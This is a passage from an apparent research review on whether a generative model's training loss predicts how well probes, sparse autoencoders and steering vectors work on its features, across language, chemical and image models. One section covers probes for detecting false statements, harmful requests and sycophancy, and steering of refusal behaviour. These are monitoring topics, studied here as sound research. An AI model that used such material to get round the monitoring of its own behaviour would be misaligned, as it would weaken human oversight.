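Finally, the two studies measure different things. Benchmark answers come from a model's predictions. Two models at the floor make identical predictions on text like their training data, so they must give the same answers to any question posed in such text, however different their hidden features are. They may still differ on unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues cite work by Xie and colleagues in which larger models were better at learning from examples in the prompt than smaller models with a similar loss.

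GLP falls between these cases. On Luo and colleagues' fitted curve, the largest GLP for Llama1B ends at a loss of about 0.76, far above the floor of 0.52, so its loss could still be a good guide to its usefulness. But probing relies on GLP's hidden units, and Liu and colleagues found differences in hidden units that the loss did not reflect.

### Usefulness as trained and after fine-tuning

A pretrained model can be useful as it stands or as a starting point for fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. One model can be more useful than another before fine-tuning but less useful after it, because fine-tuning changes the parameters and may damage what the model had learned.

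Interpretability depends mainly on how useful a model is without further training. Probes and SAEs read the activations of a frozen network, steering edits those activations, and GLP's weights stay fixed after training. Fine-tuning matters when the host is a chat model, because developers make chat models by fine-tuning pretrained ones. Much of the newer evidence is about fine-tuning, and only part of it applies to interpretability.

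### Weight decay

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that the pretraining setting with the lowest loss was often not the best after fine-tuning. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, and developers commonly set its strength to 0.1. The researchers pretrained several versions of each model that differed only in this strength, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including six that require step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the best of the strengths they tried, and its last column is based on the reasoning tasks.

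| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Lowest pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two choices agree only for the largest model, for which Han and colleagues tried just three strengths.

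The difference between usefulness before and after fine-tuning is clearest in the OLMo-2 model with the longer training run. Weight decay strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave pretraining losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706. Before fine-tuning, average accuracy on five commonsense benchmarks fell as loss rose, from 61% to 60% to 56%. After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, the version with the lowest loss did worst of the three. Han and colleagues conclude that weight decay doesn't seem to affect accuracy before fine-tuning, but the five-point drop here suggests that strong decay can reduce it.

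Their probing results matter more for interpretability. They froze each model and trained linear probes to recognise the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. Stronger weight decay tended to give more accurate probes at every layer, in all five groups. In the longer OLMo-2 run, the version with the lowest loss had the best benchmark accuracy before fine-tuning, but versions with higher loss tended to have more accurate probes. This is the same split between predictions and hidden features as in the artificial text, but it appears here in models of ordinary text whose loss is not close to any known floor.

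The effect on fine-tuning seems robust. Han and colleagues fine-tuned 216 models with different learning rates, batch sizes and fine-tuning decay, and stronger pretraining decay still gave better results. The loss still has some value as a predictor, because models with a lower loss tended to do better after fine-tuning. But each group had at most ten models, and removing a single one could change the sign of the correlation. Han and colleagues also caution that for very large models with long training runs, a much lower loss may help more than stronger decay.

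### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a reversal similar to the weight-decay results, but along a single training run rather than between settings. They fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with one billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining improved the model on every task they tested. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. This was the level of a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion.

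To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. For example, if longer pretraining lowers a model's loss from 3.00 to 2.96 but increases the damage done by fine-tuning from 0.05 to 0.12, the loss after fine-tuning rises from 3.05 to 3.08.

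It is unclear how common this is in larger models. Springer and colleagues saw no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the effect appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2,500, so the larger model may not have trained for long enough to show it. The effect also depends on the type of fine-tuning. When they taught OLMo-1B to handle images, longer pretraining didn't lower its score on image tasks, but it did lower its scores on some text tasks.

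*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the growing fragility to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in sharper regions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss more. Liu and colleagues kept the rate constant after a warm-up when they tracked flatness, which may explain why longer training made their models flatter. The small models of Springer and colleagues all ended at a learning rate of zero, so differences in the final rate can't explain why longer training made them more fragile, but the longer runs did spend more steps at low rates.

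Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters at several learning rates and compared them at the same loss on the fine-tuning data. The models trained at higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their activations had rotated further from those of the pretrained model.

This happens because the rotation grows in proportion to the step size, while the improvement in the loss grows more slowly. For example, a small step might lower the loss by 0.10 and rotate the activations by 1 degree, while a step twice as large lowers it by 0.15 and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 0.30 would then take three small steps, with 3 degrees of rotation, or two large steps, with 4 degrees.

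This matters for interpretability tools that people train on a pretrained model and then use on its fine-tuned version, as Luo and colleagues did with GLP on Llama8B. These tools should transfer less well when the activations have moved further, and we couldn't tell this from the fine-tuned model's loss.

### Molecules and the search for a better predictor

Chemical language models read molecules written as strings of symbols, and researchers use them to predict properties such as toxicity. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) lowered the pretraining loss of such models by enlarging the model, adding training data or training for longer, changing only one of these at a time. They tested the models on 36 tasks, with fine-tuning and with linear probes on frozen features.

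The table counts the tasks on which lower loss went with better performance, judged by the sign of the Spearman correlation. The counts come from their task-by-task results.

| How the loss fell | Models or checkpoints | Tasks that improved with fine-tuning | Tasks that improved with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 7 | 36 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| More data | 5 | 27 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Longer training | 17 | 10 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

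Sagawa and Kojima write that 26 tasks had the wrong sign for probes under longer training, but in their detailed results the count is 22 for probes and 26 for fine-tuning.

Lowering the loss with a larger model nearly always went with better results, but lowering it with longer training usually didn't, which suggests that the loss isn't all that matters. Part of this difference may come from the range of model sizes, since the smallest model had only 60,000 parameters and was bound to do badly. The correlations also give equal weight to large and small changes in rank, so a negative correlation can reflect a slow decline after an early peak. In the longer runs, performance did peak before the model had seen all its training data once, and the probes then tended to get worse over the remaining passes.

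The models became better at predicting the symbols in the task molecules without becoming more useful for predicting their properties. This wasn't ordinary overfitting, because the loss on held-out molecules kept falling. A mismatch between training and task molecules doesn't explain it either, because the loss also fell on the task molecules.

Sagawa and Kojima tested two alternatives to the loss on checkpoints from one long run. One was flatness, measured by the trace of the Hessian. The trace fell steadily along with the loss, so it also failed to predict the plateaus and declines in performance. Its correlation with performance after fine-tuning ranged from negative to positive across tasks. A single number per checkpoint also can't predict improvement on one task and decline on another. These results suggest that flatness is not a general replacement for the loss. They don't refute Liu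 and colleagues, who used flatness to distinguish between models with equal loss, because the loss also varied across these checkpoints.

The other alternative measures the distance between the direction in which the pretraining objective would move the parameters and the direction in which the task would move them. In theory, a smaller distance should mean easier transfer. Although this measure uses data from the task, it followed much the same course on every task and correlated only weakly with probe performance. The researchers also found no clear link between a task's correlation and simple properties of its dataset, such as size or average molecular weight. They recommend testing candidate checkpoints on a small validation set from the task.

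## Are language models with lower loss easier to probe and steer?

Concepts are usually easier to read from larger language models, which tend to have a lower loss. For steering, one study found weaker effects in larger models and another found slightly stronger ones. Here the generative model is the language model itself, so the relevant loss is its loss on text.

Most of these studies compare models of different sizes and don't relate their results to loss. Size is a reasonable stand-in for loss within a family trained on the same text, because larger models normally reach a lower loss. But larger models also have wider activations and more layers, which can affect the results independently of loss. A probe on a wider activation has more inputs, and a researcher searching for the best layer has more layers to try.

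### Single neurons in larger models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation. The researchers limited each probe to a fixed number of neurons, from 256 down to one, to see how few were enough.

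On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons, but this varied by feature. Some features, such as facts about people, had dedicated neurons only in models above a certain size. Representations of parts of speech and compound words changed little with size. Other features seemed to split into more specific ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace a general neuron for capital letters with separate ones for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A one-neuron probe for capitals would then do worse on the larger model, even though that model represents capitals in more detail.

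Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied language models of up to 30 billion parameters in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, without choosing the concepts beforehand. They ran the same text through two independently trained models and looked for pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match. The number of these shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share falls by 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so the growth doesn't come from the matching method alone.

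In larger models, the shared neurons became more selective, meaning each affected the probabilities of a smaller set of words. The other neurons remained unselective. A larger model therefore has more neurons that are easy to interpret, but a neuron picked at random is no easier to interpret than one in a smaller model. One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B identified JavaScript in a collection of code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. An unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 from random selection.

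Dravid and colleagues explain the growth with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The features that lower the loss most get neurons largely to themselves, and the rest share neurons. If the feature ranked r in importance has a value proportional to 1/r^β, the number of cleanly represented features grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. The observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. If this model is right, a concept that matters to a safety researcher but does little to help predict text could remain spread over many neurons even in a large model.

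### Probes across sizes and during training

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) tested 20 base models from five families on six tasks, including detecting false statements, harmful requests and sycophancy. Each task used pairs of texts that differed only in the part that determined the label. For example, one text correctly stated that a man had served in the US Army, and the other changed this to the Marine Corps.

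They defined probe error as 1 − AUC. For false statements and the Qwen2.5 family, it fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, close to the curve

error = 0.15 N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model's size cut the error by about 14%. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The smallest Qwen model needed 8,200 labelled examples to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, and the largest needed only 240.

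The same form of curve fitted every family and task, though the reduction in probe error per doubling of model size ranged from 7% to 24% between families. Curves fitted to a family's smaller models predicted the error of the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. This is good evidence that probe performance can be forecast from model size.

The improvement in larger models is weaker evidence that loss predicts usefulness. Their wider activations may account for some of it, since the probes take the full activations as input. Liu and colleagues removed this advantage in their experiments on artificial text by reducing all features to 512 numbers. Larger models also store more facts, and a probe can't detect a false statement about someone's military service if the model contains no information about him. This part of the improvement probably does accompany lower loss, because stored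 facts help a model predict text.

A model's width and depth stay fixed during training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that probes on a fixed middle layer became more accurate as several Pythia models trained. Since loss normally falls during training, this supports the claim that models with lower loss are easier to probe, and model size can't be the whole explanation. But other things also change during training, including the learning rate and the size of the activations.

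The Pythia study also suggests that a probe can improve in ways the loss doesn't reflect. It examined questions with six candidate answers that a 1.4-billion-parameter model got wrong. In some cases, a probe found the right answer although the model gave it less than a one-in-six chance. The number of these cases rose from 64 to 147 during training, even though the model was making fewer errors overall by then. The researchers chose the best probe layer separately at each checkpoint, so the increase may partly reflect a change of layer.

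Probe accuracy can also stop rising while training continues, and after that a lower loss can't predict a better probe score. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) addresses this problem with an additional measure.

### Steering effects at different sizes

A good probe doesn't guarantee good steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B that were more than 93% accurate at every layer. For completing sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer with the best probe raised the target word's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer where steering worked best.

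The main evidence that larger models are harder to steer comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards or away from refusing harmful requests, using the average difference between activations on refusing and complying answers. The score was the change in how often the model chose the refusing option in a two-option question. They fitted the curve

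peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all the decline is therefore between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a further fivefold increase in size makes almost no difference.

The formula has three constants and the researchers fitted it to three models, so a close fit is no evidence that the curve has the right shape. They tried every layer but didn't vary the steering strength, so the larger models may have needed stronger steering. Multiple-choice answers also can't show whether steering degrades the text a model writes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that strong steering can do this.

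Billa found no such decline in five Pythia models, using 23 concepts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" or "Asia". The table gives the average increase in the target word's probability and a measure of output alignment. Billa calculated output alignment by applying the model's final output step to activations at earlier layers and counting how often the top word was correct.

| Parameters | Output alignment | Steering effect | Concepts with alignment above 0.1 |
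|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.055 | 0.011 | 5 of 23 |
| 410 million | 0.075 | 0.038 | 6 of 23 |
| 1 billion | 0.087 | 0.022 | 7 of 23 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.111 | 0.030 | 9 of 23 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.118 | 0.037 | 9 of 23 |

Billa describes this as a 3.4-fold increase in the steering effect, but there is no net increase after 410 million parameters. The paper also reports that the number of "steerable" concepts rose from five to nine, but this is a prediction based on the alignment threshold in the last column, not a count of successes.

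The Llama and Pythia results are compatible, because the Pythia models are mostly smaller and have had no safety training, and the task there is to change one word. FLAS, Jin and colleagues' learned steering method, also did slightly better on the larger of its two Gemma models, but they trained it separately for each model, and a fixed vector may behave differently.

Billa measured side effects by how much steering changed the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, the vector for continents raised the target's probability by 0.198 and changed the unrelated predictions by a KL divergence of 0.059. The vector for mammals and birds had two-thirds as much effect on its target and about a sixth of the side effects. Longer vectors had larger side effects, with a correlation of 0.96. These figures compare concepts within one model, so they don't show whether larger models lose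 more quality for the same steering effect.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering had a positive average effect but moved 29% to 43% of examples in the wrong direction, depending on the prompt format. It worked better on datasets where the differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that steering also works better when the two sets of activations are further apart. These measures can differ between concepts in the same model, and a single loss figure can't capture those differences.

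### Steering during training

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) steered checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model towards six emotions. Steering for anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, then improved sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and remained hard to control. Prompting could make the model express anger earlier in training than steering could.

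This resembles the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, and it makes forecasting from early checkpoints just as hard. Since the emotions became steerable at different times, no single loss value could mark when steering starts to work.

The exact timing is less certain. She and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue before steering it, so a late start might partly reflect how well the earlier checkpoints learned from that data. ChatGPT graded the emotion in each answer by comparing it with an answer from the steered final model, which counted as 10 out of 10. This could favour later checkpoints, whose answers are likely to resemble the final model's.

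### Why a better model might be harder to steer

One possible reason is that a vector of fixed length is shorter relative to an activation with more coordinates. If each coordinate has a typical size of 1, an activation with 2,048 coordinates has a length of about 45, and one with 8,192 has a length of about 91. A vector of length 9 is 20% as long as the first and 10% as long as the second. Transformers usually rescale an activation before each block of computation, so the vector's relative length matters more than its absolute length.

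Ali and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it may not account for the Llama results, because they calculated a new vector from each model's activations, and those vectors could have been longer in larger models. A fair test would set each vector's length as a fraction of the average activation, as Luo and colleagues did for GLP, and try several fractions. A study by She and colleagues found that the best strength was about three times as high for one of two 7-billion-parameter models, but didn't investigate why, so size alone doesn't determine how strong a vector needs to be.

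Ali and colleagues suggest instead that later layers "drown out" the vector, because larger models do more computation after the edit. They offer this as an analogy with a long train of thought and didn't test it either. Later layers might also actively correct the edit, using other information in the activation or the prompt about what should come next.

Billa's results on Gemma-2-2B are indirect evidence against a general damping effect. At layers where steering failed, small random changes to the activation tended to alter the output more, per unit of length, than at layers where steering worked. Later layers were evidently not erasing every change, though they might still remove a concept vector. The results also compare layers of one model, not models of different sizes.

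Gurnee and colleagues switched off a single neuron that responded to French in each of two models. This raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 44 times as many neurons, so a larger network can depend much less on any one neuron. Steering may not weaken in the same way, because a steering vector changes many coordinates at once.

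A lower loss could also make steering look weaker when researchers score it by the change in probability. Suppose a vector adds 2 to the log-odds of the word "Paris" when the right answer is "London". If a weak model starts with a probability of 0.05 for "Paris", steering raises it to 0.28. A better model might start at 0.005, and the same increase in log-odds would raise it only to 0.036. Reporting the change in log-odds as well as in probability would show whether the vector itself had become less effective.

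Output alignment has the most direct support as an explanation of why steering affects some concepts more than others. Across concepts, it had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect in each of five models, although some of that correlation comes from concepts for which both were near zero. But alignment can't explain why steering would weaken with model size. In the Pythia models, alignment rose by more than half between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, while the average steering effect stayed the same.

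### Separating loss from size

None of these steering experiments compares models of different sizes at the same loss, or models of the same size at different measured losses. She et al. come closest, with checkpoints that are all the same size, but they relate steering to training progress, not loss.

Two experiments described earlier separate loss from size, and neither supports using loss alone to predict probe accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that probes were more accurate on larger models with almost the same loss. Han and colleagues found that, among models of one size, stronger weight decay tended to improve probes even when it raised the loss.

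The Pythia models would allow a similar test for steering, because they share their training data and have public checkpoints. Researchers could pair an early checkpoint of a large model with a later checkpoint of a smaller one that has the same loss on held-out text. They could then steer both with vectors of the same relative length and compare the effects at equal fluency. If the two responded equally well, loss would be a better guide to steering than size. Any difference between them would have to come from something other than loss, such as width, depth or the amount of training.

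## Does the loss of an image model predict the quality of its features?

When researchers enlarge one design of image model or train it for longer, its features usually improve as its loss falls. Loss is much less useful for choosing between designs, partly because most of the variation in an image's pixels does little to help recognise what the image shows. A feature here is an activation inside the image model, and researchers usually test feature quality by measuring how accurately a probe on the frozen network identifies the object in a picture. Image models are a useful comparison for GLP because it also predicts continuous numbers under a squared error, and people also want to use its hidden units.

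### Predicting an image piece by piece

Chen, Radford and colleagues ran an early test in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020). They shrank images to as little as 32×32 pixels, reduced the colours to a palette of 512 and trained a transformer called iGPT to predict one pixel at a time, row by row. iGPT is in effect a language model with colours as its vocabulary, and its loss is the cross-entropy of the next pixel. To test its features, they averaged a layer's activations over the whole image and trained a linear probe on the result.

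"Generative Pretraining from Pixels" plots probe accuracy against held-out loss during the training of three models, with 76 million, 455 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Accuracy rose as the loss fell, which supports the claim that features improve as loss falls. But the larger models were more accurate at the same loss, which contradicts the claim that models with equal loss have equally good features. The larger models' advantage may come partly from their width, since the probe receives 512 numbers from the smallest model and 1,536 from the largest.

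The best features came from the middle of the network. On CIFAR-10, features from the last layer of the largest of the three models scored 2.4 percentage points lower than those from its best layer. Chen, Radford and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers combine information from across the image, and the later ones use it to predict the next pixel. If so, the loss measures the final output of a computation that produces its most useful features about halfway through.

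El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to larger models, called AIM, in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models*. AIM models predict square patches instead of single pixels, and their loss is the squared error of the predicted pixel values. The team trained them mainly on two billion web images and measured their loss on held-out images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used an "attentive" probe, which learns how much weight to give each patch, whereas iGPT's probe averaged all positions.

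Loss and accuracy improved together throughout training, and larger models did better on both. The table shows the finished models' accuracy in per cent.

| Parameters | ImageNet, last layer | ImageNet, best layer | Average of 15 tasks, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 78.5 | 79.4 | 75.6 |
| 1.2 billion | 80.6 | 82.3 | 76.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.2 | 83.3 | 77.6 |
| 6.5 billion | 82.4 | 84.0 | 77.8 |

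Going from 2.7 to 6.5 billion parameters raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points at the last layer, but by 0.7 at the best one. Someone who probed only the last layer would conclude that a lower loss had almost stopped helping. Accuracy also fell on some tasks, which the averages don't show. For example, at the last layer, the largest model recognised car models less accurately than the next largest did (92.1% against 93.8%).

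El-Nouby and colleagues found that a smaller model trained for longer could reach about the same loss as a larger one trained for less time. Comparing the probe accuracy of such pairs would directly test the equal-loss claim. Their experiment with different training images comes close to this test. A model trained only on ImageNet and one trained only on web images ended at similar losses on ImageNet's held-out images, and the ImageNet model averaged 73.5% accuracy over the 15 tasks while the web model averaged 74.5%. Adding some ImageNet pictures to the web images gave the lowest loss and the highest accuracy, 75.6%. The one-point difference at similar loss is small, and it makes sense because the loss was measured on the kind of image that only the first model had trained on.

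AIM's successor, AIMv2, learns to predict captions as well as images. *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders (2024)* compares it with a model that learned to predict only captions. Adding the image objective consistently improved ImageNet accuracy across model sizes and amounts of data, so it evidently teaches the network something useful that captions don't. But the two models minimise different losses, so this comparison can't show whether a lower loss means better features.

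### A lower loss from an easier task

Changing the prediction task changes the loss even if the network learns nothing more. El-Nouby and colleagues trained their smallest model on several versions of the task, and some of the easier versions produced worse features.

In one experiment, the model had to fill in hidden patches instead of predicting patches in order. ImageNet accuracy was 77.8% with 75% of the patches hidden and 70.3% with 50% hidden, even though each missing patch should be easier to predict when more of its neighbours are visible. Training on very small crops also makes prediction easier, because neighbouring patches in a small crop look alike. Accuracy was 77.7% when crops could be as small as 8% of the image and 78.2% when they covered at least 40%.

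The order of the patches mattered too. Reading row by row gave 77.4%, while a fixed random order gave 75.7%. Features were better when the patches were about equally hard to predict throughout the image than when prediction became steadily easier. The average loss doesn't distinguish between these two patterns. El-Nouby and colleagues think a task that stays hard forces the network to retain more information about the image.

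Attaching a larger prediction network, or head, during training also improved the features. Accuracy was 78.2% with the head and 75.4% without it. The proposed explanation is that the head handles the pixel-level detail, so the main network can represent the content of the image. A developer who judged the complete model by its loss would therefore be judging the head too, even though it is discarded after training.

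### Reading features from a denoiser

A diffusion model outputs an estimate of the noise or of the clean image, so it isn't obvious where in the model to look for features. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners*. They pass a noisy image through the trained network once and train a linear probe on one layer's activations, averaged over the image. They then try other layers and noise levels and keep the best combination.

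Luo and colleagues read GLP's meta-neurons in a similar way. The University of California, Berkeley thesis *Interpreting and Controlling Generative Models* explicitly connects the two kinds of work. It starts by using the features of image generators to match corresponding parts of different pictures, and ends with a diffusion model trained on another network's representations.

Xiang and colleagues mostly tested U-Nets, which shrink an image to a coarse grid and then enlarge it again. On CIFAR-10, the best features came from the middle of the enlarging half, with a small amount of noise added to the image. Layers near the input have combined little information from different parts of the image, and layers near the output have to produce exact pixels.

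A similar argument probably explains why probes work best at an intermediate noise level. With almost no noise, the network can copy most of its output from the input and has little need to represent what the picture shows, while too much noise hides the object. The best level varies with the model and the type of probe, but the pretraining loss averages over all levels, including many that the probe never uses.

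In *Revelio* (2025), Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and examined which pet photographs activated each feature most strongly. In the coarsest layer, features grouped animals by their position in the picture. Two blocks later, features picked out particular breeds, such as Persian cats. In the next block, features responded to textures such as grass, and classifier accuracy fell sharply.

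The best layer also depends on the task. For Caltech-101, whose categories include elephants and sailing ships, the coarsest layer had the features most specific to individual categories, perhaps because rough shape is enough to tell such objects apart. These layers all belong to one network with one loss, so a user can't use the loss to choose between them.

### Better pictures without better features

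Much of the evidence on diffusion models relates feature quality to FID, a measure of generated image quality, rather than to loss. The two metrics can rank models differently because loss measures the error of single predictions on noisy real images, while FID evaluates images generated through a long chain of predictions starting from pure noise.

Xiang and colleagues compared FID with probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 for models with different noise settings, at several points in training. In general, models that generated better images also had better features, with two exceptions.

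Probe accuracy peaked after about 1,000 passes through the training images, while FID continued to improve until 2,000. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the network first learns the content of images and then learns details that people can barely see. Sagawa and Kojima found a similar pattern in chemical language models, whose loss kept falling after their features had stopped improving.

The other exception was a model trained with 64 noise levels instead of 1,000. It couldn't generate meaningful images, but its features were better than those of the other restricted models. Its noise settings may explain the poor images. Each step adds a little noise, and after only 64 steps, about half the variance of the noisiest training image still comes from the original picture. Generation starts from pure noise, which this model was never trained on. Its poor FID therefore doesn't show that it was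 bad at the denoising task it had learned, or that its loss was high.

Xiang and colleagues also compared their basic model with a newer one that generated better images, and probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.5% to 95.9%. They conclude that improving generation naturally improves recognition, but the newer model also had a larger network, a different training method and extra variation in its training images. Any of these could have improved the features directly.

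Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning*. They started from a diffusion transformer designed to generate ImageNet pictures and changed it step by step to get better features. A separate network, the tokenizer, first compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, and the transformer works on this grid instead of the pixels. The table shows the accuracy of a linear probe on the first half of the transformer as each change was added to the previous ones.

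| Model | Probe accuracy | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5% | 11.6 |
| No class labels as input | 62.5% | 30.9 |
| Tokenizer without perceptual loss | 58.4% | 54.3 |
| Tokenizer without adversarial loss | 59.0% | 75.6 |
| More training on cleaner images | 63.4% | 93.2 |

Every change made the generated images worse, but the final model had the best features. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that feature quality isn't correlated with generation quality. Five models from one sequence of changes are too few to establish this in general, especially since the researchers were looking for changes that helped the probe. But the results do show that choosing a design by FID can lead to one with worse features.

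The first change is the most informative about the loss. The original model received the class of each image, for example "goldfish", as an input. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that it therefore had less need to infer the class from the image. The label can only help in predicting the clean image, so the lowest possible loss with the label is no higher than without it. Providing the label can thus lower a model's loss while making its features worse.

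The other changes alter the tokenizer or the noise schedule, so the losses before and after them aren't comparable. These results are evidence against judging features by FID, but they don't show whether loss would predict feature quality if the tokenizer, noise schedule and set of inputs were fixed.

### Why most of the loss has little to do with recognition

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) offers a general explanation for why a model that reproduces images well can still be bad at recognising them. A model reduces its squared error most by capturing whatever varies most, which in photographs is often the background and the broad areas of light and colour.

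Suppose we describe each picture with two independent numbers, one for the brightness of the background (variance 99) and one for the shape of the animal's ears (variance 1). Only the ears distinguish cats from dogs. An autoencoder that can store just one number has an average squared error of 1 if it stores the brightness and 99 if it stores the ear shape. Training will make it store the brightness, so a probe on its code will do no better than chance at telling cats from dogs. If it has room for both numbers, the error can fall to zero and the probe can succeed, but storing the ear shape accounts for only 1% of the total reduction in error.

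To test whether real images are like this, Balestriero and LeCun used principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions in a dataset by how much the data varies along them. They kept only some of these directions in every image, then trained a new classifier on the filtered images. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the classifier reached 45% accuracy using the directions with the most variance, which held 90% of the total, and 55% using those with the least, which held 20%. (The two sets overlap, so these shares add up to more than 100%.) The part of the image that matters most for reconstruction was therefore less useful for recognition.

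The mismatch was larger for detailed photographs and for tasks with many classes. It mostly disappeared for images without a background, where the object accounts for most of the variation. Reconstruction loss should predict feature quality better in such cases.

They also found that autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first and the others much more slowly. This helps to explain why features can keep improving long after the reconstructed images look good. It may also explain why the loss predicted feature quality well for iGPT and AIM. Large models that have trained for a long time have presumably captured most of the coarse variation already, so the remaining differences in their losses depend more on the details that help recognition. In the example with the ears, the probe's accuracy depends only on the last part of the fall in error, from 1 to 0.

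One of the AIM experiments fits this explanation. El-Nouby and colleagues got 76.2% accuracy when the model predicted raw pixel values and 78.2% when they first rescaled every patch to remove differences in brightness and contrast. Rescaling removes some of the variation that dominates the squared error but that doesn't identify the object.

A result from Chen, Liu and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They replaced the tokenizer with PCA on 16×16-pixel patches and got the best features when they kept only 16 or 32 of the 768 components per patch, discarding the directions with the least variance. But 256 patches with 16 components each still leave 4,096 numbers per image, enough to show outlines and parts of objects. The useful detail probably lies between the broadest areas of colour and the finest texture, so removing either extreme can help.

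### Two autoencoders with the same loss

Balestriero and LeCun also compared two autoencoders at matched loss. They trained both, which had the same design, on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. One was trained only to reconstruct the images, while the other was also trained to keep the classes apart, using a classifier attached to its code. The two had the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, but probe accuracy at a given error ranged from about 50% to almost 90%.

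The extra training signal did not worsen reconstruction because the information it added accounts for so little of the variance. Like the sabotaged language models of Liu and colleagues, this pair of autoencoders is artificial, since one of them had access to the labels.

Adding noise or hiding parts of the image can also direct training towards more useful features, without labels. For linear networks, Balestriero and LeCun prove that hiding patches can help, although the best patch size depends on the dataset. They also prove that adding Gaussian noise to the images makes no difference to how well these networks' features serve any classification task. Diffusion models rely on Gaussian noise too, but the proof does not cover them because they are far from linear and train on many noise levels. Xiang and colleagues report a probe accuracy of 95.9%, which shows that diffusion models can learn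 good features.

Rescaling activations in GLP's training reduces the problem of unequal variance but does not remove it. Coordinates that rise and fall together still form high-variance directions, so a concept in a low-variance direction contributes little to the loss.

### Borrowing features from a recognition model

If good features also help generation, teaching them to a diffusion model directly should improve its images. *Representation Alignment for Generation (2024)* tests this with REPA, which adds a loss term that brings the diffusion transformer's features closer to those of a recognition model trained without labels. This significantly improved the generated images and made training converge faster.

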